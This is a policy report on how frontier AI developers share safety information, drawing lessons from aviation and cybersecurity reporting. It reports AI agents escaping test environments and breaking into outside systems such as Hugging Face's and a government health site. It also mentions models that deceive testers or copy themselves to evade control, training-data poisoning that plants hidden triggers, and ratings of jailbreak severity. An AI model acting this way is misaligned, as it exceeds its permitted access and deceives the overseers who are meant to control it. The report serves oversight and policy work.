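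The companies have a genuine safety argument, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic warned in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that foreign governments could use such models for cyberattacks and mass surveillance. But it also objected that copying helps foreign developers overcome the competitive advantage that American export controls are meant to preserve.

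City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* instead presented the effort as a defence of the companies' "commercial edge" against cheaper Chinese models. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that the Forum had begun as a body for safety research and best practices and had since become a channel through which companies coordinate to detect copying.

The sharing most likely served both purposes. The agreement allows members to use information only for safety and security, but blocking a copier also protects revenue. This makes the episode a poor test of the channel. It shows that fierce rivals can exchange detailed intelligence when all of them gain from it, but we still don't know whether one of them would report a discovery that embarrassed it or delayed its next product.

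### Near misses and the public's right to know

In May 2026, the Forum set out how it thinks information about risks should flow. It distinguished three activities that people often confuse.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Continuously | Within a set period after a defined event | As soon as a company identifies an incident |
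| Who is involved | Companies, researchers and governments, all telling each other | A company, which notifies an authority | The company's own teams, with outside help if needed |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the harm and recovering from it |

Warning five rivals about the virus jailbreak would be information sharing. If somebody used the jailbreak and caused harm that met a legal definition, the company might have to notify the government, which would be incident reporting. Closing the attacker's account and blocking the prompt would be incident response.

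Sharing is usually voluntary, while reporting is usually a legal duty. The Frontier Model Forum wants near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, to stay mostly voluntary. It argues that a duty to report every anomaly would send regulators so many trivial reports that the serious ones would be hard to find. It also fears that companies would tell each other less if doing so could legally require them to notify the authorities. The Forum told a government workshop the same month that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

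The Forum also warns against short deadlines. A company that must explain an incident within days may have to guess at the cause, and officials could then act on a wrong explanation. A law requiring companies to file reports also doesn't by itself ensure that the recipient has enough staff to act on them.

These are reasonable points, but the arrangement leaves regulators and the public badly informed. Near misses are often the first sign that a safeguard is weak. If companies discuss them only with each other, officials may not learn about the weakness until someone has been hurt, and customers can't tell a careful developer from a lucky one. The Center for a New American Security (2025), a Washington think tank, found that voluntary sharing between AI developers and the federal government already faced hurdles. It expected voluntary sharing to prove insufficient as companies had more to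 lose from being open.

The Forum recommends that companies with a duty to report help define which events they must report. Its own members have an interest in that definition, because reporting laws would apply to them. The companies' knowledge would improve the definition, but they might also try to narrow it.

Officials have other sources of information. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that many frontier developers already have voluntary channels to the government, and advised lawmakers to strengthen these instead of creating new ones. Officials can also test some models before release under agreements with individual developers. These tests can show what a model can do, but not necessarily that an employee stopped an attack last week or that a safeguard failed for an hour without consequences.

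Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has backed a formal process for disclosing significant AI incidents to the government, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* (2026). Limiting disclosure to significant incidents would probably exclude most near misses. The risk of swamping regulators with trivial reports justifies defining reportable near misses carefully, but it is a weak reason to leave all near-miss reporting to the companies' discretion.

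### A coordinator between companies and government

O'Brien and colleagues proposed a different route in 2024, after interviewing 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Their scheme is loosely based on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the people who can fix it before making it public. The scheme applies this practice to dual-use capabilities, which are model abilities that could seriously threaten public safety but may also help defenders.

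A finder sends evidence of a capability to a coordinator, preferably an office inside the US government. Finders include developers, contractors, government testers and independent researchers. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to defenders, who can reduce the harm. Defenders include government agencies, AI companies and businesses outside the AI industry, such as firms that make DNA to order.

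In one scenario, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure without human help. It tells the coordinator, which alerts the federal cybersecurity agency. Officials confirm the result and inform the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Agencies then use the model to find and repair weaknesses in essential services. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little because the defenders have had time to finish their repairs. A shorter lead would leave many systems exposed.

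This scheme could do things that the Forum's agreement cannot, because six AI companies can retrain their models but can't repair a power grid. If the law protected whistleblowers, a coordinator would also hear from people whose employers want them to stay silent. O'Brien and colleagues noted that many employees and contractors had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no whistleblower protection. Companies also had reasons to withhold information, including the fear that an agency with poor security would leak their secrets.

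O'Brien and colleagues also had two doubts about the Forum. In 2024 it was unclear how far members would exchange their test results, and companies outside the Forum might not be able to share through it. The 2025 agreement partly resolves the first doubt because it covers capabilities of concern. The second will remain until the Forum opens its channel to other companies, which it plans to do.

O'Brien and colleagues expected between 100 and 1,000 reports a year and estimated that an office of 15 people could handle them for only about $8 million. They expected most reports to come from five to ten companies and assumed these companies would test their models roughly every quarter. More frequent testing or many weak reports from the public would raise the volume.

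Vague definitions could be a bigger problem. Many of the experts interviewed thought nobody had defined dangerous capabilities precisely enough. A company may then report everything because it fears punishment for silence, or nothing because it doubts the law protects its report. Test results are also hard to compare, because a test built for one company's model may not run properly on another's. And while an agency already deals with disease, none had clear responsibility for some other dangers, such as a model that could copy itself and evade control.

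The United States moved away from this scheme in January 2025, when President Trump revoked an executive order from President Biden that had required developers to report some test results to the Commerce Department in 2024. It moved back towards the scheme in July 2026, when the White House said it would form a group of AI developers and providers of essential services to share the software vulnerabilities that advanced models find, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). In cybersecurity, this group does much of what the coordinator would do. Biological risks and loss of control would still need their own arrangements, and separate proposals for an AI information-sharing centre partly address that need.

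### Looking for dangers before anyone finds them

A warning system can only pass on dangers that somebody has already noticed. To anticipate others, companies need threat models, which describe who might cause harm, what steps they would take and where AI would help them. The Forum held bi-monthly meetings where biosafety experts from inside and outside its member companies worked on these models. The meetings were an informal kind of expert elicitation, the practice of collecting specialists' judgments about events too rare or too new for good statistics. They contributed to guidance in May 2025 on when a model's biological abilities call for further testing or stronger safeguards.

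Threat models help researchers decide what to test. The Forum's AI Safety Fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses 322 questions to measure whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Many questions include photographs or microscope images, because someone struggling with an experiment would probably show the model what had gone wrong. The questions are available to company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. Another grant paid for about 1,000 prompts covering the steps someone might take to make a bacterial weapon.

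Common tests help with the comparison problem that O'Brien and colleagues described, because a shared result means roughly the same thing to everyone. They also save each company from inventing its own test. But they can make companies' blind spots more alike. If all six companies rely on the same 322 questions, all six will overlook whatever the questions leave out, and there is less benefit in having six companies search separately. Companies probably need both common tests and private ones that their rivals have not copied.

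Forecasts are another way to anticipate risks. In testimony to Congress, Meserole cited researchers who predicted in early 2025 that the top score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos reached 93% that spring. Meserole argued that the new models' skill at cyberattacks therefore should not have surprised anyone.

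This seems right about skill, but a rising score doesn't show how a model will behave once it has that skill. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that, by August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that one of their models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. OpenAI's case was the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. All three companies belong to the Forum. The similar incidents suggest that they underestimated the same danger, but the disclosures don't show whether any of them warned the others in time to help.

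Letting a competitor test a model might expose such shared mistakes, at least where the competitor uses different methods. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercially available models, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026). Each company would have used the same kind of connection that software developers use, and neither would have kept the other's data. Because the agreement covered models already on sale, a dangerous one could have reached the public before the competitor tested it.

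Two days later, Ehsan relayed a news podcast's report that the deal had reached the contract stage but was then dropped for unknown reasons. Ehsan suspects that commercial fears played a part. A tester learns where a rival's model is weak and can collect its outputs for distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic had been working together to stop Chinese companies from collecting outputs for that purpose.

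## What have aviation and cybersecurity learned about getting competitors to report problems?

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

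An AI developer that finds a flaw its competitors may share is in much the same position as that airline. Aviation has worked on the problem for 50 years, and banks, utilities and technology companies have exchanged warnings about cyberattacks since the late 1990s.

### Reporting to someone who cannot punish you

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It soon decided that more people would report if somebody else read the reports. By August it had agreed to hand the work to NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 with FAA funding. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else can use it to report hazards and mistakes, including their own.

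The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA protects the identity of a pilot who reports a mistake, such as descending below the assigned altitude and climbing back before anyone is hurt. The report form has a strip with the pilot's name and contact details, so that an analyst can ask questions. NASA stamps the strip with the date, sends it back and keeps no copy. Analysts also delete anything else that could identify the people involved, which leaves the pilot with the only proof of who wrote the report.

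That proof matters if the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, such as from radar data. The FAA can't use the report as evidence. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
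- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot should have known about it.

A pilot who tells NASA about deliberately breaking a rule gets confidentiality but no leniency. Someone who reports an accident or a crime gets neither, because NASA forwards those reports to the authorities with names attached. Without these exclusions, people could file a report to escape responsibility for serious harm.

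NASA also bars its analysts from holding a continuing job with the FAA or an airline. According to the FAA, nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management as of 2021.

The system now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month. In February 2026, a slightly quieter month, NASA received 8,846 reports and sent 36 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard, about one for every 250 reports. The Frontier Model Forum worries that compulsory reporting of near misses would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. NASA's record suggests that specialist staff can sort many minor reports if that is their main job, but it doesn't show how companies would behave if the law required them to report.

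The reports have contributed to changes such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. But NASA does not check whether reports are true, as its *ASRS Database Online* warns, and people choose what to report. A rise in reports about one airport could mean that the airport has become more dangerous or only that more pilots have started filing reports.

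### How reports become safety measures

To tell these possibilities apart, analysts need to know how many flights went well. If crews report 20 steep descents in 40,000 landings at one airport and 10 in 5,000 landings at another, the second airport has fewer reports but four times the rate (0.2% versus 0.05%).

American airlines have pooled safety data since 2007 through an FAA programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. It combines voluntary reports with measurements that aircraft record in flight. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data. An airline can compare itself with the industry average but not with a named competitor, so it can learn that it has a problem without its rivals finding out and using that in their advertising.

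The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, founded in 1997, uses the pooled data to decide what to do. According to one of its presentations, its members include the airlines' trade association, Boeing, Airbus, engine makers, unions for pilots and controllers, and the FAA. They look for the most serious risks, develop measures such as new training or equipment, and choose the most promising. Decisions require consensus, and airlines adopt the measures voluntarily. The FAA's presence probably helps, because an airline that refuses a sensible measure knows the FAA could make it compulsory.

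The team's original goal was to cut the rate of fatal accidents in American commercial aviation by 80% within ten years. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* credits the team's measures with an 83% fall in fatality risk by 2007. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* gives the same figure for 1998 to 2008, but also credits new aircraft, regulations and "other activities".

How much the team achieved depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody knows. The table shows several possibilities, given a ten-year fall of 83%.

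| Assumed yearly fall in risk without the team | Fall over ten years without the team | Further cut in the remaining risk due to the team |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 83% |
| 5% | 40% | 72% |
| 10% | 65% | 51% |
| 15% | 80% | 14% |

Luck may also have played a part. Fatal airline crashes are so rare that one or two can change the trend, and the team began work soon after two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people. Some improvement was likely after such a bad year even if nobody had changed anything. But if the team made little difference, risk must have fallen very fast on its own, and airlines probably wouldn't have spent 20 years on measures they thought useless.

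Because of its success, the team had fewer accidents to learn from. By 2016 it was moving from studying past crashes to looking for warning signs in everyday flights, according to NHTSA (2016), the American road safety regulator. The team's next goal was to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025.

In January 2025, an army helicopter and an American Airlines passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. There had been warning signs for years. *Số phận Cục Hàng không Liên bang Mỹ sau loạt cảnh báo*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, cites accident investigators' data showing that helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport had come too close more than 15,000 times since 2021, passing within one nautical mile horizontally and about 120 metres vertically of each other. At least 85 of these were near-collisions.

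FAA head Bryan Bedford accepted the criticism. He told a Senate subcommittee that "the issue was not a lack of data" but a failure to turn data into action (*Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*). In March 2026, the FAA stopped controllers in busy airspace from relying on pilots to see and avoid each other when helicopters and aeroplanes cross paths. An exchange for AI developers could also fail to turn data into action if every member receives a warning and none has a duty to respond.

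Outsiders may find such failures harder to spot in future. The team is now part of the larger US Aviation Safety Team, and in October 2026 the FAA exempted most of what companies voluntarily tell that body from freedom-of-information requests. According to AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*, the exemption also covers information on whether companies have carried out recommended improvements. The FAA has a good reason to protect candid reports, and the exemption doesn't cover crimes, falsification or reckless conduct. But passengers have a stronger claim to know whether an airline kept its promise to adopt a measure than to know what a pilot confessed.

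### Who runs the cybersecurity centres?

Cybersecurity relies more on companies reporting problems to each other. In 1998, President Clinton encouraged industries that run essential services to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). Banks and other financial firms created one of the first in 1999, a non-profit that its members fund and govern. State and local governments also have a centre. The Department of Homeland Security designated it in 2010 as their main source of threat intelligence, according to a letter from Senate Democrats.

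Companies are still founding new information-sharing centres. In 2026, eight American telecoms firms, including AT&T, Verizon and Comcast, set one up because each had blind spots in its own defences. ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* (2026) reports that the companies' chief information security officers make up the board. The Frontier Model Forum's directors mostly come from policy and public affairs. Security chiefs are better placed than policy staff to judge whether a warning is useful and to get their companies to act on it.

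Members need to know who will see a warning before they send it. Many centres use the Traffic Light Protocol, in which the sender attaches one of five labels to show how widely the warning may be shared.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals to whom the sender gives it |
| Amber, strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| Amber | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need it |
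| Green | The wider community of defenders, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

A recipient who wants to share information more widely than its label allows has to ask the sender. An AI developer could mark a working jailbreak red and a general description of the technique green, so that smaller companies learn what to test for without getting the prompt. The labels are not legally binding, and a centre that expels a member for ignoring them still can't undo the disclosure.

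### Why members listen more than they talk

In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) analysed why companies might join such an exchange and then hold back. An example with two invented firms illustrates their reasoning. Each firm wants protection worth 10, which it can get by spending 10 on its own security. If one firm shares half of what it learns, every 1 it spends also gives the other firm protection worth 0.5.

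| Who shares | Firm A spends | Firm B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Only B | 5 | 10 |

When both share, they get the same protection for a third less money. But if A stops sharing while B continues, B has to spend the full 10 again. A now gets protection worth 5 from B and needs to spend only 5 itself. B could save money the same way, so both may stop sharing and end up back at 10. Gordon and his colleagues concluded that an exchange needs some incentive to keep members contributing.

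Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) were more hopeful in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, which added competition for customers. In their model, sharing and spending on security reinforce each other. Sharing is also more valuable for large firms and for firms whose products are close substitutes, which describes frontier developers well. But both papers rely on mathematical models, and their different conclusions show how much the results depend on the assumptions.

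In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated exchange fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one major federal contributor stopped sharing. Sharing can depend on a few contributors even when an exchange has many members.

AI companies have been slow to disclose their own failures. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI and other developers revealed further cases of agents breaking out of their test environments. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, they often did so weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found out. Companies may have warned each other privately before then. If they did not, voluntary exchange failed to provide warnings about the kind of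 unexpected problem it is meant to catch.

### Plans for an AI centre

In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, a centre for sharing information about AI threats. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the White House's cyber office. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2025), had already published a voluntary playbook for sharing information about AI security in January.

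Progress on an AI information-sharing centre was slow. In February 2026, a senior CISA official described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and gave no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). IT-ISAC, the technology industry's centre, had already argued for using existing centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. This makes sense for a bank attacked by an AI agent, because the bank already has somewhere to report it, but less sense for a developer whose model has learned to deceive its testers, since a bank can do nothing about that.

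Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose a centre that connects frontier developers with national security agencies. They worry about attackers who secretly change how a model behaves, for example by poisoning its training data. They cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of several sizes. Developers train on much of the same public text, so one company's discovery of a planted document could protect the others. Intelligence agencies might also know who planted it.

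Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank ways of improving AI security. They ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's contributors work for companies that sell AI security services, though these companies would benefit less directly from better sharing than from some of the other proposals.

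The government has built something narrower. In July 2026 it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for sharing software flaws. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reported that AI companies, cybersecurity firms, banks and utilities would use it to avoid searching for the same flaws twice. Engineers from industry and government check the findings and decide which to fix first. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle then discloses flaws through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used for this purpose.

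Gold Eagle includes developers of open-source AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* (2026), so it may reach companies outside the Frontier Model Forum. But the White House has not named the participants, and companies would still need a different channel for reporting jailbreaks and biological risks.

In October, Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and essential services. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that it did not include CISA, although CISA helps run Gold Eagle. On 12 November, it discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents. *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the task force had adopted no rule by then.

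### What legal protection would members need?

Companies that share information about cyber threats in the United States rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It lets them exchange threat indicators and defensive measures with each other and the government, and protects specified kinds of monitoring and sharing from lawsuits. The law is due to expire on 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, with the backing of 35 business associations, but the bill stalled in the Senate, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Companies are unlikely to build their reporting habits around legal protection that could expire within days.

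Even a permanent extension would leave gaps. The law may cover a jailbreak, which resembles a software vulnerability, but a test showing that a model can guide someone through growing a virus looks much less like a cyber threat indicator. An AI centre would need a safe harbour (a rule protecting specified conduct from liability) that explicitly covers such findings.

Australia is considering a form of protection closer to the FAA's. After an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, the Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would require frontier developers to report incidents rapidly. A parliamentary committee had recommended limits on how a company's voluntary disclosures could be used against it. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement did not mention such limits, although the government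 accepted a separate recommendation to explore them. Without such limits, large penalties would give a company's lawyers good reason to argue that an awkward event doesn't count as an incident.

### Why AI incidents are harder to compare

Developers could copy much of the aviation system directly, including an independent body to receive reports, leniency for honest mistakes and exclusions for serious harm. They could also let individuals report. A mechanic can write to NASA without asking the airline's lawyers, whereas the Forum's agreement covers exchanges between companies.

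Aviation's anonymity would be much harder to copy in AI. Pilots for airlines and air taxis sent NASA 4,695 reports in February 2026, so any one of them is difficult to trace. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a report about an unusual ability in an unreleased model might identify its developer even with the names removed. A reporting system for AI would therefore have to rely more on limiting what recipients can do with a report than on hiding who sent it.

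Aviation also has agreed categories. Everyone in the industry knows what a near midair collision is, but AI developers have few such definitions. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July, compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems and then got into Hugging Face's. One company might record this as a single escape, another as two break-ins. A third might not count the escape at all if no outsider had been affected. (Nuclear operators, who also study each other's mishaps, at least share a good deal of standard equipment.)

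Cybersecurity has partly solved this problem with a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods. CISA added it to its reporting form in November 2026 so that analysts could connect attacks that look unrelated, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Agreeing on what companies must report has taken longer. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of essential services to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the detailed rule was still under White House review four years later. AI models change too quickly for developers to wait that long for definitions.

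Even with shared definitions, incident counts alone would not give the base rate, or how often something goes wrong under normal use. Suppose a developer reports 40 agent escapes in one quarter and 80 in the next. If its agents ran for three times as many hours in the second quarter, the rate fell by a third, but if they ran for the same number of hours, it doubled, unless the company had become better at noticing escapes.

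Unlike airlines, developers can run the same task thousands of times and count the failures. This measures how a model behaves on that task, but not how often customers give it similar tasks. To measure that, companies would have to disclose how much people use their agents and for what, which is commercially sensitive. A neutral organisation could hold those figures, as MITRE does for the airlines, and tell each developer only how its own rate compares with the average. But there are so few developers that even an average could reveal a rival's figures.

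## How does a new risk become a shared norm, and how is the norm revised?

A warning about an escaped agent helps only the companies that hear it and act on it. To change what a whole industry does, somebody has to turn the warning into a practice that developers expect of each other, then revise that practice as models improve. Joint bodies tend to do this in about eight stages, though they often merge or skip some.

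| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Somebody notices a problem | The finder keeps quiet |
| Triage | People decide whether it is serious and whether other firms share it | Trivial reports crowd out important ones |
| Working group | Experts from several organisations study it | Only large firms can spare the staff |
| Draft | The group writes down a practice | The wording suits the authors' own products |
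| Agreement | Members approve the draft | One objector delays it or waters it down |
| Publication | Outsiders can read and criticise it | Details help attackers |
| Adoption | Companies change what they do | They sign and carry on as before |
| Review | Members revise the norm | Nobody has the job of starting |

### Consensus or majority?

At the agreement stage, a body can require every member to agree or let a majority decide. Suppose each member independently has a 90% chance of accepting a given draft.

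| Number of members | Chance that all accept | Chance that at least two-thirds accept |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 98% |
| 20 | 12% | More than 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | More than 99% |

Real negotiators do better than this because they rewrite the draft to win over objectors. Most standards bodies also define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition, so a member with mild doubts can let a draft through. But each rewrite takes time and often makes the text vaguer. Majority voting is quicker and can keep a demanding provision in. However, a company that lost the vote can later ignore a voluntary norm, so consensus probably makes more sense for a body that cannot punish its members.

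### Principle, threshold or test?

The drafters also have to decide how precise to make a norm. These invented norms all deal with AI agents that escape their test environment.

| Form | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Agents must not enter outside systems without permission | Quick to agree and slow to go out of date | Companies can argue about whether they complied |
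| Threshold | Stop testing if agents escape in more than 1 in 10,000 runs | Everyone knows when to act | Somebody has to justify the number |
| Test | Run 1,000 set tasks and count the escapes | Results are comparable | Developers can train their models to pass |

A threshold is of little use without a test that can show whether it is met. If a norm permits an agent to escape in at most 1 in 10,000 runs, an agent that escapes twice that often would still get through 1,000 runs without an escape 82% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, a company would need about 30,000 runs with no escapes. Drafters who pick a strict number may therefore be committing members to far more testing than they realise.

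A consortium can review its norms on a fixed schedule or in response to events. If it reviews them every two years, a problem that appears at a random time will wait a year on average to be considered. A review triggered by an accident happens sooner, but near misses that companies keep private won't trigger one, and reviewers may address the causes of that accident while overlooking other risks. A consortium can also combine the two approaches by setting a date for the next review in case no event prompts one earlier.

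### How the Frontier Model Forum writes guidance

The Frontier Model Forum usually publishes a short issue brief first and later covers some of the same subjects in a longer technical report. For its July 2024 brief, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, it interviewed safety experts from its member companies and held workshops with them. It wanted to document practices the experts had already begun to agree on, with comments from outside researchers "where possible".

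Nine months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) opened a series of technical reports on safety frameworks, the published policies that link a model's measured abilities to required safeguards. In the series, the Forum shares lessons from the first companies to use such frameworks and acknowledges that best practice is still changing in some areas. The Forum moved faster on other subjects, publishing a brief on thresholds in February 2025 and a technical report on them in June, according to its list of publications.

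This method is quick because it mostly records what members already do, so they have little reason to object. For the same reason, it is poorly suited to getting companies to do something expensive that none of them does yet.

It is hard to tell how much the guidance changes behaviour. By February 2026, every member had published a framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's technical report on the subject. But the Forum requires applicants to publish guidelines for handling their models' risks, and companies had promised governments such frameworks in 2024. Members might well have written their frameworks without the Forum's reports.

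The Forum's new jailbreak ratings are more precise than most of its guidance. Anthropic published an early draft of its own severity scale in its announcement that its Fable 5 model was available again. It was developing the scale with partners in Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported the draft on 3 July. The Forum released its version in November, so the industry went from one company's proposal to a joint one in about four months.

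The Forum's method gives a jailbreak zero to three points on each of four questions: how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The first question matters most. A jailbreak that gets a model to help flood a website with traffic scores zero for added ability if an attacker can already buy that service, as Ferreira explains. A jailbreak scores three if it makes the model about as capable as one with no safeguards.

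This baseline changes as freely available tools improve. If they catch up, a jailbreak that earns a high score in 2026 might earn zero in 2028, even though the model and the jailbreak are the same. This keeps attention on techniques that give attackers something new, but it also makes a score hard to interpret without its date.

The Frontier Model Forum plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and to revise its rating method as new jailbreaks appear. It advises against relying on the current version while it collects comments.

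### How MLCommons turned a list of hazards into a test

MLCommons has gone furthest in turning general worries into a measurement. Its AILuminate benchmark tests whether a general-purpose chatbot gives harmful answers. A working group chose the benchmark's 12 hazard categories by consensus (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*).

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
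| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes; intellectual property; defamation; privacy; hate |
| Dependent on context | Sexual content; specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice |

A category is too broad to test directly, so the group wrote guidelines that define which answers break the rules, and assembled prompts meant to provoke such answers. Some are practice prompts that developers can use to improve their models. MLCommons keeps the others hidden, because a developer that knew them could train its chatbot to refuse those exact requests without making it any safer. This means outsiders cannot check whether the hidden prompts are fair, and have to trust MLCommons.

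There are too many answers for people to read them all, so specially trained language models judge them and human raters check a small share. The chatbot then gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, for each hazard and overall. Excellent requires that fewer than 0.1% of its answers break the guidelines. The other four grades depend on how the chatbot compares with a reference system built from existing models.

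| Grade | Answers that break the guidelines, relative to the reference | If the reference breaks them 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Very Good | Less than half as many | Below 1% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times as many | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times as many | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than three times as many | Above 6% |

A chatbot that breaks the guidelines 2% of the time would earn a Good here. If MLCommons switched to a safer reference that breaks them 1% of the time, the same chatbot would fall to Fair. A relative scale lets MLCommons raise its expectations without negotiating a new number, but buyers need to know which reference a grade is based on.

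MLCommons grades chatbots but sets no pass mark, leaving customers, companies or regulators to decide what is good enough. This makes agreement easier, since nobody in the working group has to accept a rule that would keep their employer's product off the market. That is a real concern because employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia contributed to the benchmark. Its many contributors also included people from universities, the non-profit SaferAI and the European Commission's AI Office.

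MLCommons revises the benchmark by issuing new versions. It released version 0.5 and used the feedback to build version 1.0. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that version 1.0 tests only single questions in American English. The test would miss a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request at first but gives in after ten minutes of persuasion. They planned to add longer conversations, more languages, images and possibly a category for bias.

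MLCommons later added a jailbreak test. It reported that all 39 models it tested did worse under attack than in the ordinary safety test, so a company that had relied on its original grade would have overestimated its model's safety. A fixed benchmark also becomes outdated even when its questions stay secret, because attackers can develop methods it doesn't cover.

### Revising the rules for selling DNA

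Companies that make DNA to order began revising a joint safety norm before AI developers had one. Several of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 because a customer might order genetic material from a dangerous organism. Members agreed on a common protocol for screening both customers and the sequences they order.

| Date | Version or update | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
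| 2009 | First protocol | Concern that buyers could misuse made-to-order DNA |
| 2017 | Second version | American government guidance in 2010 |
| 2024 | Third version | Stricter American guidance in 2023 |
| Reported in 2025 | Update to screening | Advances in AI protein design |

The 2010 guidance recommended screening orders of at least 200 base pairs, the units of DNA length. In 2023, the government recommended that companies begin screening sequences as short as 50 base pairs within three years. A shorter minimum catches more harmful sequences, but it also produces more false alarms to investigate, because short sequences from harmless and harmful organisms are more likely to match by chance.

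The first revision took eight years and the second took another seven, which would be too slow for AI models. The consortium moved much faster when AI changed the problem. Governments seem to have mattered too. A company has less reason to fear losing customers to a competitor over a stricter rule if officials are asking every seller to meet it.

### Should formal standards bodies write rules for the newest models?

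The slowest route is through organisations such as ISO, whose standards are used by companies and governments worldwide. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, use them or work for rival bodies. They focused on standards for making language models fair.

The interviewees respected the formal bodies' procedures and international membership, but an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months. If ISO had begun one on the day OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, companies would receive it between January 2028 and July 2029. Faster procedures exist, but Roberts and Ziosi think they are still too slow for AI and that their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to shape the process to suit their own interests.

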